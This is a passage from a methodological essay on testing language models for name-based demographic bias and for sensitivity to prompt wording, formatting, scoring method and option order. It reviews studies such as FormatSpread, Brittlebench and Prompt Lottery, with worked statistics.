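| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

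DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often on the Blind versions as on the swapped pairs, or more often, so their flip rates do not show that they are sensitive to gender. Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano flipped clearly more often on the swapped pairs than on the Blind versions. The comparison is not exact, because the Blind prompt also lacks the patient's age, and a model may be noisier on one prompt than on another.

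The direction of the flips is again more informative than their number. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356. This is good evidence of a gender effect, even though the model's flip rate shows none. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where the woman was rated less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Some of these flips may be medically defensible, since a patient's sex can affect the likely diagnosis. Young and Matthews left only 22 cases, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, unpaired for this reason.

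They also report that DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.00 in the Blind condition, and treat this as a benefit of removing the patient's details. But without those details the prompts are identical, so a model's responses to them can differ only by chance, and the ratio would be close to 1 for any model.

To separate the name from the stated gender, Young and Matthews changed one at a time for two models. When they changed only the gender, 11.0% of DeepSeek's ratings flipped, with 1.57 flips against the woman for each one against the man. When they replaced the name with another from the same gender and racial group, 9.9% flipped and the ratio was 1.02. That is no more than the noise in the Blind condition, so the change of name had no visible effect. Much of the bias seems to come from the stated gender. The study did not test a name typical of the other sex while keeping the stated gender the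 same, which would have shown what the name adds.

Changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of Gemini's ratings and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, yet changing both flipped just 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name reinforces the gender and makes the ratings more stable. A simpler explanation is that they ran Gemini's single changes through a different service from the original cases. Removing the name and gender on that second service flipped 18.0%, so this rate and the two for single changes may mostly reflect the change of service.

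The effect of fairness instructions is also hard to interpret without repeated trials. When the prompt told the models to ignore demographics, the flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions can draw attention to demographics, but the instruction may only have made the models' answers more random.

### Building a pool of names

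An audit with one name per group cannot tell an effect of the group from an effect of the name. Suppose the names within each group differ in their effect on the invitation rate, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a tester uses $k$ names per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 5 percentage points, this is 7.1 points for one name per group and 2.2 points for ten names per group. Running the same two names thousands of times doesn't reduce the 7.1 points. Treating a few words as if they stood for all words of their kind is a mistake psychologists call the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

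The groups also need to match in how common their names are. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames, some of which people associate with the upper class. Such surnames are often rare, so a model that reacts to rarity could appear to react to class. The study therefore compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and ten rare ones that carry no class label. It also rotated eight common first names across the groups.

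Eight models guessed which schools and universities people with elite, rare and common surnames had attended. All eight linked elite surnames with high status more strongly than they did rare ones, so rarity does not explain the association. The gap between elite and common surnames ranged from 6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The same surnames had little effect on decisions. Eight models scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under each surname. A non-significant difference may only mean that a test was too small, so Abdullah X set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations either side of zero in advance and tested whether the effect fell within it. It did for five models. The results for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano were too imprecise to tell. Llama 4 Maverick favoured elite surnames by 0.095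 standard deviations, but the interval was too wide to rule out an effect beyond the margin.

Models with stronger associations did not show clearly larger effects on decisions (r = 0.20), though eight models are too few to rule out a link. The plan included repeated runs, but Abdullah X cancelled them when spending reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75. The averages still allow a comparison between groups, but it is unknown how much individual scores would vary from run to run.

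A prompt without a name is not a neutral baseline. Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores when a surname appeared, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Comparing only elite surnames with no surname would have suggested a bias against the upper class, even though elite surnames lowered scores the least.

The same name can suggest different things in different regions. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. Young and Matthews drew their names from US population statistics, which suits Boston patients but would not suit German job applicants. Famous names are unsuitable for the test because a name like Einstein on a physics application brings to mind one person rather than a group.

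### Subtracting the effect of a new name

Swapping names within a group shows how often a model's answers change when the group stays the same. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, built this control into a measure of gender bias. Models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in passages from fiction, each with two men and two women. For every passage, the researchers made a second version in which the two men swap names and the two women swap names. They then made two more in which the men become women and the women become men. People checked that the right answer was in the same place in all four versions, and the researchers removed passages about real people.

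Let $I_{\text{within}}$ be the share of same-gender pairs of versions in which the model is right once and wrong once, and $I_{\text{across}}$ the same share for pairs of opposite gender. The measure is

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{across}} - I_{\text{within}}.$$

For BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, inconsistency was 20.8% between names of different genders and 16.0% between names of the same gender, so $\Delta I$ was 4.8 points. Changing the name at all accounted for most of the apparent effect of gender, but the gap was still statistically significant for all four models tested.

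Like the item instability (INS) described earlier, the measure detects changes that cancel out in an average. BERT-large's accuracy for men and women differed by 0.5 points, which was not significant, but its $\Delta I$ of 2.3 points was.

The subtraction works for random answers too. Suppose a model invites an applicant with probability $p$ under names from one group and $r$ under names from the other. If the calls are independent, the expected difference between the two flip rates is

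$$p(1-r)+r(1-p)-\left[p(1-p)+r(1-r)\right]=(p-r)^2.$$

With the earlier probabilities of 0.8 for Thomas Berger and 0.6 for Amina Yusuf, 44% of pairs flip across groups and an average of 40% flip within them. Subtracting the second rate from the first removes the repeat noise and leaves 4 points, or $0.2^2$. Because the gap is squared, a 20-point difference in the applicant's chances appears as only 4 points. Squaring also hides which name has the higher probability, so a tester needs to report $p-r$ as well.

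### A shift in level and a change in spread

Abdullah X's result concerns the average score, but a name can also change how widely scores vary. JobFair, Wang and colleagues' 2024 framework for testing hiring bias, separates these effects into *level* and *spread*. Suppose four equally good CVs each score 70 under men's names and score 60, 80, 60 and 80 under women's names. The average is 70 in both cases, so the level is the same and only the spread differs. An employer who invites everyone above 75 would invite two of the women and none of the men. If the cutoff were 65, all the men would be invited but still only two of the women.

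A tester can check for both effects by averaging the score differences between matched CVs to measure the change in level, and comparing the standard deviations of the scores to measure the change in spread. If the scores for the women's CVs are more spread out, the tester needs repeated trials on each CV to find out why. The model may be responding more strongly to differences between the women's CVs, or its scores for the same CV may vary more from trial to trial. The two effects can't be separated for a yes-or-no verdict on one CV, because the probability of "yes", $p$, also determines the variance, $p(1-p)$.

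### One name, several signals

A common objection to name audits is that a name never signals only one thing. The name Amina Yusuf suggests a woman and probably a Muslim family, and a model may also associate it with a certain age, income or country of birth. If the model invites her less often than Thomas Berger, the comparison doesn't show which of these associations caused the difference.

A tester can remove some of this ambiguity by stating the other facts. The hospital cases gave every patient's age, so the model did not have to infer it from the name. A CV can give the same date of birth, school and postcode under both names. But these details may look odd with one of the names, and the model may still use the name.

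The tester can also vary sex and origin separately by adding a woman with a German name and a man with a Muslim name. This gives four groups, so the tester can compare women with men within each origin, and the two origins within each sex. The tester still has to match the groups for class, as Abdullah X did for rarity. Asking the model what it associates with each name can help with this. But these associations are weak evidence of how the model will decide, because across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, their strength had a correlation of only 0.07 with the effect on scores.

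Whether a test needs to separate the traits a name suggests, such as religion and class, depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know whether the model disadvantages applicants with names like Amina Yusuf's can use the total effect of changing the name, since those applicants bear it whatever its cause. Showing that the model discriminates by religion, or by class, requires a design that separates the two.

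## How far do wording and formatting move the results?

Rewording an instruction or changing a prompt's layout may move a model's score by less than a point or by tens of points, depending on the model, the change and how the tester scores the answers. Unlike a new name, a new layout adds no information about the applicant or the patient. If the answer still changes, the model may be reacting to irrelevant details, the scorer may have misread a reply, the new version may differ slightly in meaning, or the change may be due to chance.

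### Layout, wording and a single character

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread that varies only the layout of a prompt. Given a prompt of the form "Passage: … || Answer: …", it can put the label "Passage" in capitals or replace the colon or the double bar with another mark. It can also mark a list of options with letters or Roman numerals. The wording of the labels, instruction and question stays the same, so every combination of these choices should mean the same thing.

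The *spread* is the difference between the best and worst accuracy across prompt formats. With ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points. For GPT-3.5, a search of 320 formats per task found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Running every format on every question would take too many model calls, so the tool uses half its calls to look for the best format and half for the worst, and sends more questions to the formats that look most extreme so far.

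No format was good for all models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, switching to a different format gave the other model a lead of at least two points in 14% of cases. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A researcher who compares two models under a single format could therefore get a clear result that another format would reverse.

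In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 200 paraphrases for each of 25 tasks. It made some by rephrasing the original instruction, and others by describing the task and then writing instructions from that description, either in one call or in three calls that also drew on examples. An annotator read every paraphrase and removed the faulty ones. Up to 16 open models then answered 100 questions per paraphrase. Including some smaller experiments, the study covers 20 models and 39 tasks.

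Kendall's $W$ measures how well the paraphrases agreed on which models were best. It is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was above 0.85 for only two of the 25 tasks and as low as 0.27 for one. The same edit could also have opposite effects on closely related models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46%.

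Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should use many wordings of an instruction, and that the right way to summarize the scores depends on who will use them. A company that will write its own prompt can choose the wording that suits the model, so it needs the score under the best wording. A developer who wants a model to handle whatever wording people use needs a score closer to the average across wordings. This choice can affect how models compare. On one benchmark, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 under their best wordings but fell behind on average, because they did badly on many of the others.

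In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what is probably the smallest change anyone has tried. Many benchmarks place a few solved examples before the question, and Su and colleagues changed only the character between those examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could rank any of the three models first by choosing the character.

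GPT-4o had an even larger gap of 45.6 points, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. These figures imply that the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the total squared variation, and that GPT-4o was moderately sensitive to the other 29 characters, with a standard deviation below 6 points. Telling a model in the prompt which character separates the examples improves its score, by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the loss may therefore come from the model failing to recognise where one example ends and the next begins.

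### Why the gap grows with the number of versions

The gap between the best and worst scores is a poor measure of sensitivity because it grows with the number of prompt versions tested, even if the versions are equally good. Another version can widen the gap but never narrow it.

Suppose that under every wording a model has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly. On 100 questions the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4$ points, so some wordings will get 84 and others 76 by luck. The expected gap is:

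| Equally good wordings tried | Expected gap between best and worst score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points |
| 30 | 16.3 points |

Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem, because each new wording can favor either of two nearly tied answers. As with the *GSM-Symbolic* scores, the calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard, so the gaps in the table are upper limits.

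Chance can't explain the results for single characters. If Su and colleagues used MMLU's full test set of about 14,000 questions, 30 equally good characters would typically give a gap of less than 2 points. Chance matters more for FormatSpread, where ten formats tested on 1,000 questions each could produce a gap of up to about 5 points even if they were equally good. That is a large part of the median spread of 7.5 points, but a tiny part of the largest, 76. Sclar and colleagues call their spreads lower bounds because testing more formats could only widen them. That is true if the questions stay the same, but some of the measured gap may be due to chance and would disappear on new questions.

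Picking the most extreme pair has the same effect on rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues report that for 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Each task had 175 to 240 paraphrases, and so between 15,000 and 29,000 possible pairs. Kendall's $W$ is better evidence because it uses all the paraphrases, although scores on 100 questions are noisy enough to change the order of closely matched models by chance.

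A tester can avoid most of this by reporting the standard deviation across wordings, which doesn't grow systematically with the number tested. A tester who needs the worst case can pick the best and worst wordings on half the questions and measure the gap between them on the other half. In the example above, the average gap on the second half would be zero.

### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of change, in four groups, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level changes add typos, delete short words such as "of", insert spaces, or merge and split words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. For the last group, GPT-4o rewrote the question by changing its vocabulary or its syntax, or with no limit on what it could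 change.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the wording or formatting changed, using prompts without worked examples. The first number in each cell is the average loss across the group of changes, and the second is the largest loss from any one change. A minus sign means a gain.

| Group of changes | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3-70B | Llama 3.1-8B |
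|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word level (6 changes) | 3.2 / 6.5 | 5.5 / 9.3 | 2.5 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 7.5 | 5.8 / 9.4 |
| Padding (3) | −0.2 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 4.0 / 5.4 | 3.2 / 6.7 | 9.5 / 21.6 |
| Augmentation (3) | 1.0 / 1.6 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 1.4 / 1.9 | 5.2 / 14.8 |
| Paraphrase (3) | 0.1 / 0.4 | 5.0 / 5.7 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.9 | −2.6 / −1.8 |

The paper's headline figures are the losses from the worst change in each group, which are often about twice the average loss. Using the worst change also makes smaller groups of changes look less harmful. If no change had any effect and the scores varied only by chance, the worst of six would still fall about 1.3 standard deviations below the baseline on average, and the worst of three about 0.8. Romanou and colleagues calculated how much the losses depend on the choice of benchmarks. For word-level changes, the 95% interval runs from 4.2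 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so it's unclear which model loses less.

GPT-5 lost between 3.6 and 9.3 points under every change except padding. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.7 points, nearly as much as adding a persona, which lowered it by 4.0. These losses are oddly similar for such different edits and may have a common cause, such as a baseline that was unusually high for some unrelated reason. Repeated runs of the baseline would help to check this.

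#### Did the questions still mean the same?

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the right answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. They checked the four word-level changes that seemed most likely to fail this test: typing errors, deleted short words, merged words and split words. Three experts compared a sample of original and altered questions, and GPT-5 then judged 2,400 more pairs. It found five failures, which gives the reported pass rate of 99.8%. In some of them, splitting "greater than" or deleting a word such as "to" had made the relation between two quantities unclear. About 98% of human ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5.

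The check shows that nearly all the altered questions were still answerable, but not that they were as easy to read as the originals. The default setting for typing errors misspells each word with a probability of 0.5, far more often than most people do. GPT-5 and the experts also saw the original next to the altered text, which makes a garbled word much easier to decode, while the model under test saw only the altered text.

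#### The brittleness score

A model's answers can vary because some questions are harder than others or because it reacts to the wording. To separate these, let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $\bar Y_i$ be the model's average on question $i$. The total variance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar Y_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_j(Y_{ij}).$$

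The first term is the variance between questions, and the second is the average variance between versions of the same question. The *brittleness score* is the second term as a share of the total. Suppose a test has two questions, each in four versions, and the model answers all four versions of one question correctly but only two of the other. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The brittleness score is $0.125/0.1875$, or 67%.

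Differences between versions of the same question accounted for roughly half the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. On MMLU and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the share was more than half. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models already have about the same knowledge of the material on these tests, so they differ mainly in how well they handle altered text.

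The score is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version only once and so couldn't separate that effect from random variation between runs. A model that answered every question by coin toss would score about 94% with 16 versions. The open models' answers should be nearly the same on every run, so random variation matters mainly for the commercial models, such as GPT-5, which doesn't allow temperature zero. The score also depends on which changes the researchers chose, since harsher changes would raise it for every model. It can be used to rank models tested in the same way, but a result such as half the variance being "due to wording" doesn't apply to language models in general.

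#### Rankings

A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure makes the effect look larger than it is because it includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, to 0.94. For most changes, the average correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91 without worked examples and above 0.90 with them, equivalent to roughly one to four such swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63 without examples and 0.74 with them.

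### How much comes from the scorer?

A scorer that accepts only one form of answer can make a stable model look unstable. If a model replies "B" to one prompt and "the second option" to another, a program that looks for a letter will count these as different answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this kind of scoring.

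The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates written by GPT-4o. The templates varied the wording of the instruction, the way it asked for the answer, and whether the options had letters or numbers. They then compared two scoring methods. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options and didn't use a written reply. The alternative let the model reply freely and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether the reply matched the right answer.

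On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under the rigid method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge scored the answers. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most 2.5 points, so 17 is probably a misprint for 1.7.) For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 with the rigid method and 0.92 with the judge.

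Rule-based scoring can work as well as a judge if it recognises equivalent answers. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule-based scorer simplified each expression and checked whether it equalled the correct answer. The rank correlation was 0.96 with both methods.

The judge improved rank correlations much less on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the correlation for the same four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. The correlation was 0.90 with all seven models, but three of those are commercial, and a few large differences in ability are enough to keep much of a ranking stable.

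Hua and colleagues' data on individual questions also count against their broad conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, so the automatic scorer could not cause errors. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions had the same mark under every template. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% did, so the model got 24 of the 50 questions right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 66% for questions about long stories and 68% for MATH.

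However, agreement across all 12 templates is a strict test, like agreement across all ten runs. A model that answers a question correctly under 95% of wordings has a 54% chance of answering it correctly under all of 12 randomly chosen ones. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for GPQA Diamond, which implies that switching between two randomly chosen templates changes whether the answer is correct on at most about 16% of questions. That is still far more than the nearly constant average scores suggest, because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

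Rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate how much a model's *average* score depends on the template, and on easy questions it may account for nearly all of the apparent effect. On hard questions, changing the template still switches many individual answers between right and wrong.

### Is the judge itself steady?

Scoring answers with a model instead of rigid rules only helps if the model's verdicts are stable. They seem to be stable for short answers with a known solution. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same scores, and the judge's marks closely matched the majority of the human annotators.

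Judges are less reliable when they have to rate quality. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 880 items with two wordings of the judge's instructions, points out that the raw disagreement between wordings includes the judge's variation when the same prompt is repeated. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured both the disagreement and this variation in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each of several established prompts for judging dialogue, summaries and answers to questions. Five models then judged the same material under all five versions of each prompt, at a temperature close to zero.

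They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five identical runs gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, but the text gives 0.24 for the whole study. Ten people who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

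In the same paper, identical runs at a temperature of 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39. Rewording the prompt at a temperature near zero thus caused about as much disagreement as random sampling does with an unchanged prompt.

Agreement depended on the task. Kappa averaged 0.69 when judges decided whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for correctness, 0.28 for scoring open-ended replies from 1 to 10, and 0.26 for the general quality of a dialogue. The length of the scale explains some of the difference, since this form of kappa counts a 7 against an 8 as a full disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because the judges of dialogue quality only answered yes or no.

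Rankings sometimes stayed stable even when individual verdicts did not. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under the five wordings. For open-ended dialogue, every wording gave the same order on one dataset, and only 10% of positions changed on another. When the judge assessed whether answers to factual questions were correct, a task where individual verdicts tend to be steadier, 43% of positions changed, and Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. This is probably because the four models were almost equally good at the factual questions, so small changes in the verdicts were enough to reorder them. Each ranking used only 100 samples.

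Combining verdicts from several wordings may help. On three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues kept a score only if at least three of the five wordings produced it. Those scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with about 0.54 for a simple average. But on tasks that weren't yes-or-no, only 59% of cases reached a majority, and these were probably the easier ones. When the researchers used the average for the remaining cases instead of dropping them, the advantage disappeared on two of the three datasets. They also did not compare five wordings with five repeats of the same wording, so part of any improvement may come from asking five times.

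### Paraphrases that change the question

Some of the judges' disagreement may be justified, because a paraphrase can change the standard they apply. In Subasic and colleagues' study, a response must be "understandable" under one original prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" under its paraphrase. Someone could understand a clumsy sentence without finding it clear or easy, and would be right to answer yes to the first prompt and no to the second. Kappa averaged 0.31 on this dimension.

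To check the paraphrases, the researchers had three annotators rate how closely each pair of prompts asked for the same evaluation. The average was 76 out of 100, which suggests the tasks were similar rather than identical. People who followed these prompts still agreed well with each other, so differences in meaning can't easily explain the whole drop. They may explain part of it, since these people could have relied on a shared sense of the task and paid less attention to the exact words.

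Automatic checks are weaker still. Many studies turn both versions into lists of numbers called embeddings and measure how close these are. Subasic and colleagues' prompts had an average similarity of 0.93, and the similarity of two prompts did not predict whether a judge would give the same verdicts under both ($r = -0.11$). They take this as a sign that judges react to superficial features. It could also mean that embeddings do not reflect a change from "understandable" to "easy to comprehend". *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tests models on medical questions, using synonyms chosen by their similarity. It gives the example of replacing "auscultation" with "stethoscope". Auscultation is listening to sounds inside the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument for it, so the replacement changes the meaning of the sentence.

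How carefully a tester needs to check paraphrases depends on how the results are summarized. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that manual checks are unnecessary, although their annotator rejected 10% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 16% for another. Skipping the checks may be reasonable for an average over 200 paraphrases, but it's a poor rule for the gap between the best and worst results, because a faulty paraphrase is very likely to give the worst one. If one in ten paraphrases is faulty, a random set of ten contains at least one faulty paraphrase 65% of the time.

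A change that is harmless in one task can also ruin performance on another. Romanou and colleagues applied their word-level changes to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Qwen-32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied split words from the prompt into its program, producing lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended calculation was right, but the program couldn't run. A better model would have repaired the words, so the drop partly reflects a weakness in the model. However, the exact spelling of a name matters more in a program than in a question about history.

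### What is left for the model

The scorer probably accounts for part of the largest losses in Brittlebench too. The revised paper describes a set-up in which the model reasons freely and then puts its answer in a tag, and the scorer reads only the tag. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks at both ends lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing would give about 20% to 25% on questions with four or five options, so many replies probably contained no answer the scorer could read. In another set of the paper's results, which appear to come from comparing the probabilities of the options, padding lowered the same model's accuracy by an average of 2.4 points without worked examples, compared with 9.5 in the table above.

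A missing tag is a failure for software that depends on it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can answer correctly. A tester who stores the raw replies can have people read the ones that changed, and can count answers the software couldn't read separately from wrong ones.

For the models in these studies, a sensible paraphrase of a multiple-choice question typically changes the average score by less than a point when the scoring is sound. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.5, and the standard deviation for Gemma-2 was 0.5. GPT-5 is an unexplained exception, with a loss of about 5 points. Heavy misspelling has a larger effect and lowers scores by 4 to 9 points for the five models in the table. These losses most likely reflect a weakness in the models, since nearly all the questions remained answerable.

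Most of a model's own sensitivity to ordinary rewording therefore shows up in individual answers. The best estimate for hard questions comes from GPQA Diamond, where people marked the answers and two templates produced different results on up to 16% of questions. The model used greedy decoding, so variation between repeated runs should be only a small part of that figure. However, the templates changed the option labels as well as the wording.

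When a model judges quality, the fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.40 combines the model's reaction to irrelevant words with real shifts in the standard, and the share due to each is still unknown. People could separate the two by reading the pairs of prompts that produced different verdicts and deciding, for each pair, whether a careful reader should also have changed the verdict.

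## Does the order of options, texts or examples change the answer?

In the invented CV test at the start, reversing the options had the largest effect, cutting Thomas Berger's invitations from 16 to 6 out of 20. Order can affect an answer in several parts of a prompt: the options of a multiple-choice question, two texts that a model compares as a judge, the solved examples before a question, and long lists of candidates. A tester can reorder any of these without changing a word, so there is usually no need to check that the meaning is unchanged. The exceptions are items that refer to their own position, such as the option "all of the above", which makes no sense at the top of a list.

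### Early findings

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) gave models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 generation a few solved examples in different orders. With some orders, a model came close to the best published results, while with others it scored close to chance. A good order for one model did not carry over to another. The effect may be smaller in today's far more capable models, but testing a single order is still risky, since even four examples can be arranged in 24 ways.

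Later, *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2024) found that reordering the answer options changed models' performance substantially. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion. According to *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026), Zheng and colleagues also found that removing the letters from the options reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy. This suggests that some of the bias is a preference for certain letters rather than positions in the list.

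### A place in the list or a letter?

When "invite" moved from the top to the bottom of Thomas Berger's options, its letter also changed from A to C. The model may prefer the top of the list, or it may prefer the letter A. To find out which, the tester has to move the letters independently of the places. With two options this takes four versions:

| Version | First line | Second line | A model that always picks the first line | A model that always picks A |
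|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: invite | B: reject | invite | invite |
| 2 | A: reject | B: invite | reject | reject |
| 3 | B: invite | A: reject | invite | reject |
| 4 | B: reject | A: invite | reject | invite |

A test that uses only versions 1 and 2 can't distinguish the two models. Over all four versions, how often a model picks the option on the first line measures its preference for a position, and how often it picks the option labelled A measures its preference for a letter. Each share is 50% if the model has no such preference.

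For long numbered lists, the tester can reverse the numbering so that the top candidate has the highest number. A model that favours low numbers will then tend to choose from the bottom of the list, while one that favours early places will still tend to choose from the top. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, on lists of up to 160 candidates. The models still favoured early candidates, so a preference for low numbers can't explain that bias.

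Another approach is to have the model write out the text of its chosen option instead of its letter. When Hanna and Feng did this, reordering the options still changed GPT-4.1 mini's answer on 16.9% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 20.3% when it replied with a letter. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 16.0% and 22.5%. Most of the sensitivity to order therefore remained, although the prompt still showed letters beside the options.

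### Flip rate and RStd

Hanna and Feng tested four small models at temperature zero on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge. They asked each question with its options in every *cyclic rotation*, moving the first option to the end each time until every option had been in every position. For four options, the orders are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. The letters stayed in place, so A always labelled the first option listed.

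The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the model's chosen option was not the same in every rotation. This measure becomes stricter as more calls have to agree, as it does with identical runs. With four rotations, a model that chooses the same option 90% of the time regardless of order would flip on 34% of questions.

The second measure, *RStd*, looks for a preference that many questions share. Let $R_k$, the recall at position $k$, be the share of questions the model answers correctly when the right option is in position $k$. RStd is the standard deviation of these shares:

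$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}(R_k-\bar R)^2}.$$

The share of questions that flip and RStd can diverge, as two examples show. In the first, a model gets the first of four questions wrong only when the right answer is in position 1, the second only when it is in position 2, and so on. Every question flips, but recall is 75% at every position, so RStd is zero. In the second, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in every order and always picks the top option on the other ten. Only 10% of the questions flip, but recall is 100% at the top and 90% elsewhere, so RStd is 4.3 points.

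Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar divergence on MMLU. When it replied with only a letter, its flip rate was 54.74% and its RStd was 5.56 points. When prompted to reason briefly first, it had a flip rate of 53.25% and an RStd of 0.81 points. The change in flip rate could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 4.6 points lower to 1.6 points higher), but the fall in RStd is clear. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6%.

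Even without reasoning, a common preference probably explained only a minority of the flips. Always choosing the same position on 13% of the questions would produce an RStd of 5.56. The other flips must have gone in different directions on different questions, or been random.

Hanna and Feng also ran a subset of 100 questions four times each in the same order. Both checks require all four answers to match, so their results can be compared directly. The table shows the share of MMLU questions on which at least one of the four answers differed.

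| Model | Letter only: four orders | Letter only: four identical runs | Reasoning first: four orders | Reasoning first: four identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 0% | 13.1% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 3% | 21.3% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 1% | 33.8% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 10% | 53.3% | 27% |

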